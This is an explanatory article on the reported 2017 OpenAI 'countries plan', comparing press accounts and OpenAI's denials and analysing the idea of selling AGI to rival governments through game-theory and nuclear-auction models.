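# OpenAI's reported "countries plan": the idea of playing world governments against each other

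## OpenAI in 2017: its people, its money and its fear of an arms race

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that in 2017 OpenAI's leaders had discussed raising money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. People inside OpenAI called the idea the "countries plan". Former employees told the magazine that executives took it seriously and gave it up only after staff talked of quitting. OpenAI calls that account "ridiculous". In the statement quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, the company says that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about how to get nations to cooperate.

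In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory with fewer than 60 employees and no products to sell. Its founders had launched it in December 2015 with the distant aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI (2015) promised in its founding announcement to advance the technology "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", with no need to earn a return, and to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. In 2017 the laboratory could show visitors a program that beat top players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube in simulation. AGI did not yet exist, so anything OpenAI offered a government that year would have been a claim on future technology.

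### The people

In 2017, Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, led OpenAI day to day. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, co-chaired it with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, but his main job was at Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups. Brockman had come from the payments company Stripe and is now OpenAI's president. According to *The New Yorker*, he proposed the bidding war between governments. Sutskever voted with the board to fire Altman in 2023, later left, and now runs his own laboratory, Safe Superintelligence.

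Three other people matter to the story, and all of them have left OpenAI. Dario Amodei, a researcher, came from Google in 2016. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as policy and ethics adviser. Hedley's presentation on avoiding an arms race prompted Brockman's proposal. Jack Clark was the policy director. In late 2020 Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues left and founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and Clark is its head of policy.

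The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic is bitter. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin report in a Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima, that Amodei has likened OpenAI to a tobacco company and that Anthropic staff describe their brand as the "healthy alternative". This rivalry may bias what Clark and Amodei say about what Brockman wanted in 2017, though both men were in a position to know.

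Hagey and Jin also describe a bad year for morale. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of every employee's contributions, and between 10% and 20% of the staff of about 60 then lost their jobs. Amodei thought the firings needlessly cruel. By July Sutskever was telling Musk that the lab was "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". At that size, five resignations would have removed nearly a tenth of the staff, so talk of quitting mattered more than it would have in a large company.

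### The money

Much of the evidence about OpenAI's finances in these months comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman over the laboratory's turn towards profit. The case made years of private emails, texts and notes public. Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jury did not decide whether he was right. OpenAI has published its own selection of the papers to rebut Musk, so its commentary on them should be treated with some caution. The emails themselves are better evidence, because they contain dates and figures and were written years before the public had heard of a countries plan.

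In 2017, OpenAI had just found out how expensive its goal was. In a June 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) released in its December post on Musk, Sutskever explained that a big cluster of computers used to let a laboratory run more experiments, but not larger ones, so a university group could keep pace with Google. Researchers had since learned to use hundreds of chips for a single experiment, so the smallest cluster that could compete had grown 10 to 100 times.

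A month later he said that OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the graphics chips on which researchers train neural networks, and wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI groups, had around 100,000. The extra chips would cost up to $12 million to buy, and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially every year, although Sutskever believed that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

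The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show how far out of reach such sums were.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |

One year of the chips Sutskever wanted would have cost about 60% of what OpenAI spent in 2017, and $10 billion was roughly 350 times that year's spending. The reserve at the end of 2017 would have lasted three months. A donor had pledged a further $20 million that year, but the money didn't arrive until 2018, according to ProPublica's *Schedule O*. For comparison, the researcher Andrej Karpathy told Musk in January 2018 that DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, had operating expenses of around $250 million in 2016, not counting computing.

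OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding, but most of it never came. Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million. Musk insisted on the larger figure, arguing that anything less would sound hopeless next to Google, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. In a March post on its dealings with Musk, OpenAI (2024) put the nonprofit's total receipts at less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else. The laboratory relied on Musk much more heavily in its early years than those totals suggest. Brockman's notes of a conversation in November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), have Musk complaining that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions". The tax filings make that believable, since 70% of the contributions for 2016 and 2017 is about $33 million, and OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle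 with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his total for the first years at $38 million.

The obvious solution was to raise money from investors. In July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form, and spent the late summer negotiating over a company. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between the two sides, thought that a first round of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control and the post of chief executive. On September 20 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that these terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over and that he would pay nothing more until they firmly committed to staying. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and running costs.

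That left donations, and the founders disagreed about how much those could bring in. According to Zilis's notes from two days later, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. By November Brockman was writing that the laboratory needed at most $150 million for 2018, five times its spending in 2017. He and Sutskever told Musk that they would eventually have to raise $10 billion. Musk thought, according to Brockman's notes, that donors who saw that figure would "run to the hills".

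Hagey and Jin date Hedley's presentation to the same autumn. So the idea of selling to governments came up when the main donor had stopped paying or was close to it, the for-profit talks had failed or were failing, and the Microsoft investment that would ease the problem was well over a year away. These circumstances don't prove what Brockman said, but they help explain why someone in his position would think of governments, which are among the very few buyers able to spend billions on something that does not exist yet.

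### The race

In an arms race, rivals each build up a dangerous technology because the others do, and all end up less safe. OpenAI's founders feared one from the beginning, and they first saw Google as the rival. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, but with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk worried about DeepMind in particular. He told Brockman in February 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he attributed to it a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman and Sutskever shared the fear, and wrote in a September 2017 letter that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", whether by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind or by Musk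 himself.

From the start, OpenAI's goal of making the race safer was in tension with its method, which was to enter the race. Sutskever's July plan called for the best results in the field every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030, which CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes as comprehensive but aspirational. On July 21 Musk forwarded a newspaper article about the plan to Brockman and Sutskever. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed entirely and set out a path in three stages: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company with its own hardware from 2018, and then "Government project (when: ??)". The passage directly below this is blacked out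 in the published copy.

That last stage is the closest thing to evidence of the countries plan in OpenAI's published emails, but it is weak evidence. It shows that some months before the alleged proposal, Brockman expected a government to become involved eventually. It doesn't name a country or mention a sale. Because the exchange was about keeping the technology out of Chinese hands, the stage is most naturally read as a project with the United States alone, which would be close to the opposite of an auction that China could enter.

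The nuclear comparison came easily to people who believed they were working on something that could reorder the world and might arrive soon. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that in as little as four years there could be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment, if researchers had found the right algorithm by then. The bomb was the obvious precedent for a small group of scientists handing such power to whoever paid for the work. Brockman also borrowed from the Cold War when he told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI should adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, after the slogan of those who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war. He explained that OpenAI was not willing "to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

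This line is surprising because Brockman had supposedly wanted, a few months earlier, to set nuclear powers bidding against each other. He may have changed his mind, or the proposal may have been less serious than his colleagues remember. But the line comes from an email meant to keep Musk's support, and it appears under the heading "Moral high ground", which Brockman called "our biggest tool", so it is better evidence of how he wanted OpenAI to look than of what he had been prepared to do.

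In the summer of 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" was under way in China and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Even one billion would have been about 35 times what OpenAI spent that year. When officials pressed him for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim in several later meetings, and after one of them he promised to send evidence but never did. Altman told the magazine that he does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way. As quoted, he disputes the wording but does not deny that he met the officials or asked for money.

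Intelligence agencies found no evidence of a secret Chinese crash programme to build AGI, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. An official who looked into the matter, unnamed in the press accounts, concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", a quote repeated by Landymore in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. Altman may have had in mind the plan China published that July, but that was a public strategy for a whole industry, including its use in agriculture and manufacturing. If the officials' account is right, Altman was already trying to use one government's fear of another to raise money before Brockman, according to *The New Yorker*, suggested doing it with several governments at once.

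## What is said to have happened in autumn 2017

*The Wall Street Journal* in March 2026, *The New Yorker* in April and *The Atlantic* at the end of September each reconstructed the episode, mainly from interviews. In all three accounts, Greg Brockman needed money and thought of getting it from governments. The accounts differ on which governments, what OpenAI would have sold them, how seriously its leaders took the idea and why it was abandoned. None of them, at least as other outlets quote and summarise them, gives the proposal in Brockman's own words. The descriptions all come from other people, most of whom disliked the idea.

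### Hedley's presentation

Andrew Marantz, who wrote *The New Yorker*'s article with Ronan Farrow, discussed the plan's origins on the podcast Offline soon after the article appeared. In StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026), a transcript of the episode, he pictures OpenAI's leaders in a conference room with a whiteboard, asking how AGI could benefit humanity and not destroy it. They wanted to know how the world had handled the atomic bomb, and hired someone whose entire job was to turn the answer into a plan for AI. Marantz doesn't name this person, but the description fits Page Hedley, the policy and ethics adviser. Marantz mentions the Baruch Plan as the precedent, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected.

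Hedley then gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how to avert an arms race. According to *The New Yorker*, he proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. The *Journal* article that *To Vima* republished gives OpenAI a bigger role, in which it would coordinate first among AI companies and later between those companies and the US government, until something like an international regime for advanced AI emerged.

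The Journal's description makes Brockman's reaction easier to understand, because an organisation that sits between companies and governments is also well placed to charge them. Hagey and Jin write that he saw in the presentation "the seed of a fundraising idea". *The New Yorker*'s account is less flattering. In it, Brockman asks how Hedley's coalition would raise money and help OpenAI win, then makes his own proposal. The question about money was reasonable that autumn, since Musk's payments had stopped or were about to stop and OpenAI had only a few months' spending in reserve. The question about winning was odder, because the talk was about not racing.

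### Brockman's counterproposal

The sentence in *The New Yorker* that made the story famous is a paraphrase. In the version PC Gamer quotes, OpenAI would "enrich itself" by setting major governments, China's and Russia's among them, at odds with each other, "perhaps by starting a bidding war". Farrow and Marantz use "perhaps" only for the bidding war, which they present as a possible way of carrying out the idea.

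Hedley summarized the reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?", a line Landymore repeats. This is how Hedley understood Brockman, who may never have put it that way. The comparison also doesn't fit a bidding war well, because nuclear weapons were never auctioned. If anything about them "worked", it was deterrence, in which several powers hold the same weapon and none dares to use it.

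The plan the Journal describes is closer to deterrence. When Amodei asked which governments would be the customers, Brockman said they would be the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. He evidently meant the five permanent members: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China. Hagey and Jin don't explain the reasoning, but presumably it was that these five already keep one another in check, and that the balance of power would stay roughly the same if all of them got AGI.

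Marantz heard about something similar. He told Offline that the idea went through several iterations, one of which resembled mutually assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side attacked because each could annihilate the other. In that version, every power would have an equivalent arsenal and none would attack. He added that people who study deterrence seriously would find flaws in the analogy.

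*The New Yorker* describes Brockman as profiting from a rivalry between countries, while the Journal describes him as trying, clumsily, not to destabilize it. In both accounts the idea begins as a way to raise money, and in the Journal stability comes up only when Amodei asks about the buyers. Brockman could have wanted the money and also believed that selling to all five countries at once was the safe way to get it. The main difference between the accounts is the number of customers. An auction normally has a winner, whereas a sale to all five would have been meant to prevent one country from pulling ahead of the rest.

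The account from Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, has elements of both. In a remark to *The New Yorker* that PC Gamer repeats, he said Brockman wanted to create a prisoner's dilemma in which "all of the nations need to give us funding", so that refusing to pay would become "kind of dangerous". In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does best by making one choice whatever the other does, but if both make it, they end up worse off than if neither had. Here that choice would be to pay, because a government that refused would risk falling behind one that hadn't. Every government would therefore pay, and the world would be more dangerous for all of them than if none had.

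"All of the nations" sounds like the five customers in the *Journal*'s account, but the motive Clark attributes to Brockman, making refusal frightening, fits the bidding war described in *The New Yorker*. Clark may have been describing the same proposal that Amodei heard, without the reassuring explanation.

### The Atlantic's version

*一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that five people told Kevin Roose, for his article in *The Atlantic*, that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever came up with the plan together. They proposed that the United States and other major powers bid for the rights to the AGI that OpenAI hoped to build. The two men reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI out of private hands because it mattered so much to national security, so OpenAI might as well sell the rights now and use the money to develop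 it.

This helps a little to explain the "Government project" at the end of the path Brockman had sent Musk in July. Roose's sources describe an argument that starts from the same expectation and turns it into a source of income. The argument works best for the US government, though, because neither Russia nor China could have seized a laboratory in San Francisco. The fear of seizure therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI would have let them bid.

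Other summaries of Roose's article more clearly include China and Russia among the bidders. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) names the United States, China and Russia, as does *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). China and Russia also appear in an older, second-hand version. Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told a podcast he had heard "from multiple people" about a planned bidding war for AGI.

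It is less clear what the winner would have received. According to the Journal, Brockman wanted to sell AGI itself. 龙 writes of rights to a future technology, while 量子位 describes countries paying to compete for priority in using it. Clark mentions only funding, which could mean a purchase, an investment or a grant with expectations attached. Quite possibly nobody at OpenAI had decided, since it had no AGI to deliver.

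量子位 also offers what may be the best explanation of why the witnesses remember such different plans. OpenAI's management first imagined an international alliance in which countries would build AGI together, share the benefits and manage the risks, but this gradually became a contest between paying states. Marantz describes the same drift from a cooperative vision to a fundraising pitch, and then to a proposal to sell to governments. Witnesses would therefore honestly recall a scheme for cooperation if they remember the early discussions, or an auction if they came in later or stayed to the end.

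### From a brainstorm to a company meeting

Hedley was aghast. As thezvi quotes him, the executives were talking about "potentially the most destructive technology ever invented", followed by "what if we sold it to Putin?" He says they didn't dispute that this was the premise. Hedley used Putin as the most alarming customer he could name, and no account describes OpenAI approaching the Russian government. Marantz stresses that the discussion was hypothetical and that he isn't alleging a sale to Putin or Xi Jinping.

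*The New Yorker* notes that brainstorming sessions often produce outlandish ideas, and Hedley hoped that this one would be dropped. Instead, it became known as the "countries plan". Executives "seemed to grow only more excited about it", according to several people involved and documents from the time that the magazine reviewed.

At some point, people outside the leadership learned of the plan. A junior researcher, whom the magazine doesn't name, heard it presented at a company meeting and remembers thinking, "This is completely fucking insane." The laboratory was so small that much of the staff may have been there. One of Roose's sources, also unnamed, attended a presentation of the plan, perhaps the same one. In 龙's summary, this person compares it to technologists pitching a crazy start-up, with an eccentric plan that ends with the government paying for it all.

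Both listeners were hostile, but their accounts are useful evidence that the idea was more than a passing remark. Both describe leaders presenting a plan, and the second describes a plan with steps. Neither account shows whether the presenters were asking for approval or trying the idea out on colleagues. It is entirely possible that they were only trying it out, since this was a small laboratory where people argued about everything.

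Executives also discussed the approach with at least one potential donor, according to *The New Yorker*. Marantz said "investor" on the podcast, but "donor" fits better because OpenAI was a nonprofit. Neither he nor the passages thezvi quotes identify this person or describe a reaction. If the conversation took place, it is the furthest the plan ever got and the hardest part to explain as idle speculation, since leaders rarely joke about such things with someone whose money they need. But leaders who are desperate for money do sometimes try out half-formed ideas, and OpenAI was close to that point in autumn 2017.

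### Amodei's objections

Amodei's reaction, as reported in the Journal, is the strongest on record. Hagey and Jin write that he saw the idea of selling AGI to rival powers such as Russia and China as "tantamount to treason" and considered quitting. They don't put the phrase in quotation marks, so it may be their wording rather than his.

In December 2017 Amodei also put his objections in an email to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives, which Roose obtained. 龙 reports that Amodei thought the plan would intensify an arms race when it should be reducing one, might lead to human-rights atrocities, and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He insisted that the laboratory should aim to benefit humanity. According to 量子位, he also wrote that states differ so much in their systems and outlook that OpenAI could lose any say in how they used AGI, and he asked how OpenAI could show that it was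 working for everyone once it had sold future access.

The objections in the email went beyond treason. The treason charge concerned loyalty to the United States, so it would not apply if Washington were the only buyer. The complaint about legitimacy would still apply, because a sale to any single government would strain OpenAI's founding promise to work for everyone. The complaint about the arms race was the most pointed, because the plan had grown out of Hedley's attempt to prevent one.

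### The end of the plan

The email helps with the chronology, which is otherwise vague. Hedley gave his presentation in the autumn, and in December Amodei still took the plan seriously enough to argue against it. *The New Yorker* writes that executives spoke to the potential donor and that "later that month", after several employees had talked about quitting, OpenAI abandoned the idea. The passage quoted by thezvi doesn't specify the month. December would fit, with the email, the talk of quitting and the decision to drop the plan all falling within a few weeks, but this is a guess.

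Landymore writes that OpenAI dropped the plan "months later", which need not contradict the other accounts. The idea may well have lasted two or three months after Hedley's presentation, but it lasted a few weeks at most after the conversation with the donor. The Journal's "briefly batted around" could describe either length of time. Landymore also writes that employees "threatened to quit", which is a stronger claim than saying they talked about quitting. A threat is made to the boss, but employees may have talked about quitting only among themselves, in which case somebody would have had to tell Altman.

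*The Atlantic* gives a different ending. In 龙's summary, OpenAI finally put the plan aside because Microsoft came in, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars in 2019. Both endings could be partly true. The staff's anger may have stopped the executives from pursuing the plan in the winter of 2017, and Microsoft's money may later have removed any reason to go back to it. But if OpenAI still considered the plan an option for another year and a half, the talk of quitting achieved less than *The New Yorker*'s sources believe.

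### What OpenAI, Brockman and Altman say

OpenAI has replied twice. In its April statement, the company called *The New Yorker*'s account "ridiculous" and said the ideas "batted around" concerned "what potential frameworks might look like to encourage cooperation between nations". So OpenAI accepts that its people discussed an arrangement involving several countries, but denies that it involved rivalry between them or that anyone took such a plan seriously.

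The Journal had used almost the same expression a few weeks earlier, writing in its own voice that the idea was "briefly batted around the organization". It was referring to the sale of AGI to nuclear powers, while OpenAI keeps the casual verb but applies it to a different idea.

By September the company had become more specific. According to 龙, a spokesperson told Roose that it had briefly considered turning OpenAI into an international collaborative project, but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Admitting to the international project goes further than the April statement, because such a project would have changed what OpenAI was, while "potential frameworks" could mean almost anything. The denial about selling AGI flatly contradicts what all three news organisations report. Both accounts could be true if priority access, or an investment with access attached, doesn't count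 as selling AGI, but that argument depends on the exact meaning of "selling", and the statement reaches us in Chinese translation.

Brockman's position comes mostly through Marantz, who told the podcast Offline that Brockman says they were "never going to auction this off to evil world powers" and had a more collaborative effort in mind. The host, Jon Favreau, called this half a denial, which seems right. It rules out an auction and evil buyers, but it doesn't obviously rule out selling to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council on equal terms, which a supporter of that plan might well have called collaborative. Marantz was paraphrasing in conversation, so Brockman may have denied more than this.

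thezvi reports a different defence, that Brockman claims he was not serious. The two defences don't go together very well. A man who wanted a peaceful international project would have every reason to say he meant it. Perhaps Brockman was serious about the cooperation and flippant about the money, but nobody quotes him saying so.

None of these accounts quotes Altman on the countries plan, though Marantz and Farrow interviewed him more than a dozen times. On the podcast, Marantz defended Altman's and Brockman's intentions, saying he believes they were trying to find a way to be "the good guy". He also said that people who compare themselves to the makers of the atomic bomb will look for a role that is realistic, wins the race and doesn't make them villains.

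### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

| | *The New Yorker* | The Wall Street Journal | *The Atlantic* | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose idea | Brockman | Brockman | Brockman and Sutskever | Not stated |
| Buyers | World powers, including China and Russia | The permanent five | The United States and other major powers, including China and Russia | None |
| Purpose | Money, by exploiting rivalry | Money, without upsetting the world order | Money, before governments took AGI anyway | Cooperation between nations |
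| How far it went | A company meeting and at least one potential donor | Brief discussion inside OpenAI | A presentation, and an email against it | High-level ideas, briefly considered |
| Why it ended | Employees talked of quitting | Not stated | Microsoft invested | Not stated |

Marantz told Offline that "Everyone in the room basically agrees that some version of this happened". Everyone does agree, but only that OpenAI's leaders talked in 2017 about an arrangement between the laboratory and several countries, and that nothing came of it. Money is the whole point of the plan in the three press accounts, but the company did not mention it in either of its statements.

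OpenAI's position is weakest on the plan's purpose. The laboratory needed hundreds of times more money than it had, and Clark and the people Roose interviewed all remember the plan as a way to raise some. It would be strange if the executives had discussed a partnership with the world's richest governments in those months and payment had never come up. But the evidence that Brockman meant to frighten governments into paying comes from Clark's and Hedley's descriptions, and both men were inferring a motive.

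It is also less clear who the buyers would have been than the headlines suggest. Every list the press has published includes Russia and China, but the Journal's includes them only because they are permanent members of the UN Security Council. A list meant to preserve the balance of power would have to include both, while one meant to raise money fast would more naturally begin with rich allies such as Japan and Germany, which no account mentions. This is slight evidence that Brockman had some theory of stability in mind, as the Journal reports, and was not simply looking for the highest bidder.

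The witnesses disagree most about how serious the idea was, and part of the disagreement is about wording. The idea seems to have reached a company meeting, prompted a long email from a senior researcher and come up with a donor, without anyone having decided to carry it out. "Batted around at a high level" understates that, but none of the accounts mentions a budget, a draft contract or a call to an embassy.

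Hedley told *The New Yorker* that the plan stopped because Altman "would lose staff", a risk that always "had more weight in Sam's calculations" than the objection that the plan "might cause a war between great powers". He introduced the remark with "I feel like", so he was giving his reading of Altman's character, not reporting something Altman had told him. He also treats Altman as the one who decided, at a time when Brockman and Sutskever ran the laboratory day to day.

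Altman's actions in early 2018 make the claim plausible. After Musk had left, Altman met Amodei and promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Amodei agreed to stay in return. Hagey and Jin trace the staff's loss of faith in Brockman and Sutskever to the firings of 2017 and don't mention the countries plan, but the bargain shows how much Altman would concede to keep a researcher he valued. Hedley's contrast may still be too simple. The employees who talked of leaving presumably did so because they thought the plan was dangerous or wrong. If Altman gave way to keep them, their fear of a war helped end the plan whether or not he shared it.

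## How the scheme would have worked, and where it fails

Nobody has published a detailed version of the countries plan, and there may never have been one. Any analysis therefore has to rely on witnesses' descriptions, which fit three different designs.

In a bidding war, OpenAI would offer its future technology, or privileged access to it, to whichever government paid most, and governments would raise their offers for fear that a rival would win. In a balanced sale, all five permanent members of the UN Security Council would get the technology, so that none could use it to dominate the others. In a framework for cooperation, governments would fund a joint project and share both its results and the work of managing its risks.

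Some accounts describe a drift from cooperation to a bidding war, which has a simple economic explanation. The cooperative framework is the most attractive design and the hardest to fund. If every country benefits whether or not it contributes, each has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free riding. Brockman was worried about money and would probably have noticed this quickly. The obvious remedy is to give the technology only to countries that pay, but that turns the project into a sale, and into a bidding war if countries are frightened enough of missing out.

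A remark like "the big powers all put money in, and none of them can risk staying out" would fit all three designs, so people who heard the same discussion could disagree about which design it was about. But the designs are very different, and the bidding war is by far the most dangerous.

### The prisoner's dilemma in numbers

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to fund the laboratory. The payoffs here are invented, but the dilemma depends only on their order.

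| | B refuses | B funds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −3, B gets 2 |
| **A funds** | A gets 2, B gets −3 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B refuses, A gets 2 by funding and 0 by refusing. If B funds, A gets −1 by funding and −3 by refusing. A therefore funds regardless of what B does, and B reasons in the same way. Each ends up with −1, when each would have had 0 if both had refused, and the laboratory collects two payments. This result depends mostly on the −3, which stands for the danger of not paying that Clark described.

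One way to read the numbers is that each payment costs 1, and that a state with sole access to the technology gains 3 before paying while its rival loses 3. If both pay, the gains and losses cancel out, and each state is 1 worse off than if neither had paid. Each payment serves only to protect against the other state's purchase.

The table leaves out the danger of the technology itself, which OpenAI's founders talked about constantly. Suppose that AGI in anyone's hands carries a risk of disaster that lowers both states' payoffs by 3. A state that funds alone now gets −1, and its rival gets −6. If both fund, each gets −4. A still does best to fund if B funds, but if B refuses, A should refuse too, because 0 is better than −1. The states now have a problem of trust, and if they can solve it by reassuring each other, the laboratory gets nothing.

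Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find the same shift in a fuller model of two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. When losing control of the technology would do little harm, both race. When the harm would be greater, each would pause if it trusted the other to, and when it would be greater still, pausing is best for both. In another case, the leader pauses while the weaker state races on, hoping to catch up. Two of the paper's contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's assumption that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe is debatable, but the shift doesn't depend on the exact figure, as the small example above shows.

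OpenAI would have had to make governments afraid of one another without making them too afraid of AGI. That would have been an awkward sales pitch for an organization that existed largely because its founders thought AGI could be catastrophic.

### Charging governments not to sell

In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) work out how a seller can earn the most when a sale to one buyer harms the others. They find that the seller can charge even the buyers who get nothing, and that if the harm is large enough, the seller earns the most by not selling at all.

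Suppose owning the technology is worth 3 to each of two countries, and each loses 10 if the other owns it. In an ordinary auction, each would bid up to 13, because winning brings 3 and avoids a loss of 10. The winner pays 13 for something worth 3, so it ends up at −10, the same as the loser.

The seller can earn more by promising to sell to nobody if both countries pay, and threatening to supply the other if one refuses. Each country will pay up to 10 to keep its rival from being supplied, so the seller earns 20. The extra 7 is the net damage a sale would have done, since one country would have gained 3 and the other would have lost 10. By not selling, the seller avoids this damage and keeps the savings.

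If both countries refused to take part, they would pay nothing and lose nothing. But under the rules that Jehiel and colleagues set, a country that takes part alone gets the technology for slightly less than it is worth, so it does better to join if it expects the other to stay away. It also does better to join if it expects the other to join. This is Clark's prisoner's dilemma with much higher stakes. The most profitable form of the bidding war would therefore have looked like a protection racket, in which OpenAI took money from everyone and delivered to no one. No account suggests that Brockman went that far.

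The paper opens with real cases. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for them but worried about who else might get them. Ukraine agreed to disarm, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and another $200 million from President Clinton. Russia is thought to have cancelled debts worth about $900 million. China agreed not to sell two types of missile to Arab countries, and the United States lifted an embargo on satellite exports to China.

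These cases are the best evidence that governments will pay to stop a sale. They don't show that Ukraine set out to run such an auction. It had another good reason to disarm, because keeping the arsenal working would have cost over $5 billion a year. It also didn't have to persuade anyone that the missiles existed.

### Why governments might not have paid

OpenAI would have been asking governments to pay for something it had only promised to deliver. In the funding example, with a payment of 1 and stakes of 3, a government should pay only if it thinks the laboratory has more than a one-in-three chance of delivering. If the chance is lower, refusing is better whatever the rival does. Few governments in 2017 would have thought such a small nonprofit had that good a chance.

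The required odds fall with the price, though. If the payment were 0.03, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. The $150 million that Brockman thought OpenAI needed for 2018 was trivial for a great power, and a government might have paid it as insurance. The $10 billion he expected to need eventually would have been much harder to justify on a hunch. A worried government could also have spent the money on its own researchers, as China was already planning to do. Refusing OpenAI would not then have meant falling behind, and the −3 would have been closer to zero.

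The threat also had to be believable. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can bind itself to do whatever it has announced, including selling to one particular buyer if another stays away. OpenAI could hardly have done this when its researchers were talking of quitting over the idea. If a government had ignored the threat, the laboratory would probably have lost the people who were supposed to build the product. American officials had also already been sceptical of Altman's warnings about China.

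A promise not to sell is just as hard to keep. Ukraine could destroy its missiles, but a laboratory can't destroy what its researchers know. The theory also assumes a single object that only one buyer can own, whereas anyone who has a piece of software can copy it. A country willing to pay 13 for exclusive access would bid less if it had to worry about a second, secret sale. Spies would lower the price further. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites one that argues key ideas would leak even from a project as tightly guarded as Los Alamos, where Soviet agents obtained secrets about the bomb.

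The seller would also have to guess how frightened each government was, since none would say. Jehiel and colleagues extend their model to buyers who keep their valuations private. In that version, the seller can still charge buyers who get nothing, but sometimes sells when everyone together would be better off without a sale. An AGI auction that failed this way would have given the technology to a country whose ownership did more harm than good.

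OpenAI's biggest problem was that it was based in San Francisco, where the US government could forbid the sale. Suppose that state A is the United States and that forbidding the sale would lower its payoff by 0.5, through lawsuits, ill will and researchers moving abroad. It would end up with −0.5, which is better than the −1 it gets when both states pay. If it forbade only foreign sales and funded the laboratory alone, it would get 2 minus 0.5, or 1.5. The US government would therefore have had good reason to stop the auction if it believed OpenAI's pitch, and no reason to bid if it didn't.

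Washington can do this with export controls, rules that stop companies from selling sensitive technology abroad, such as the satellite embargo it lifted for China. It can also go further and take control of AI companies. In his 2024 interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls asking policy people in Washington whether the government would nationalise them. They told him that nationalising anything was very hard, but when he asked about superintelligence, they conceded that it would probably happen. Aschenbrenner expected the companies to work under government contract or under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

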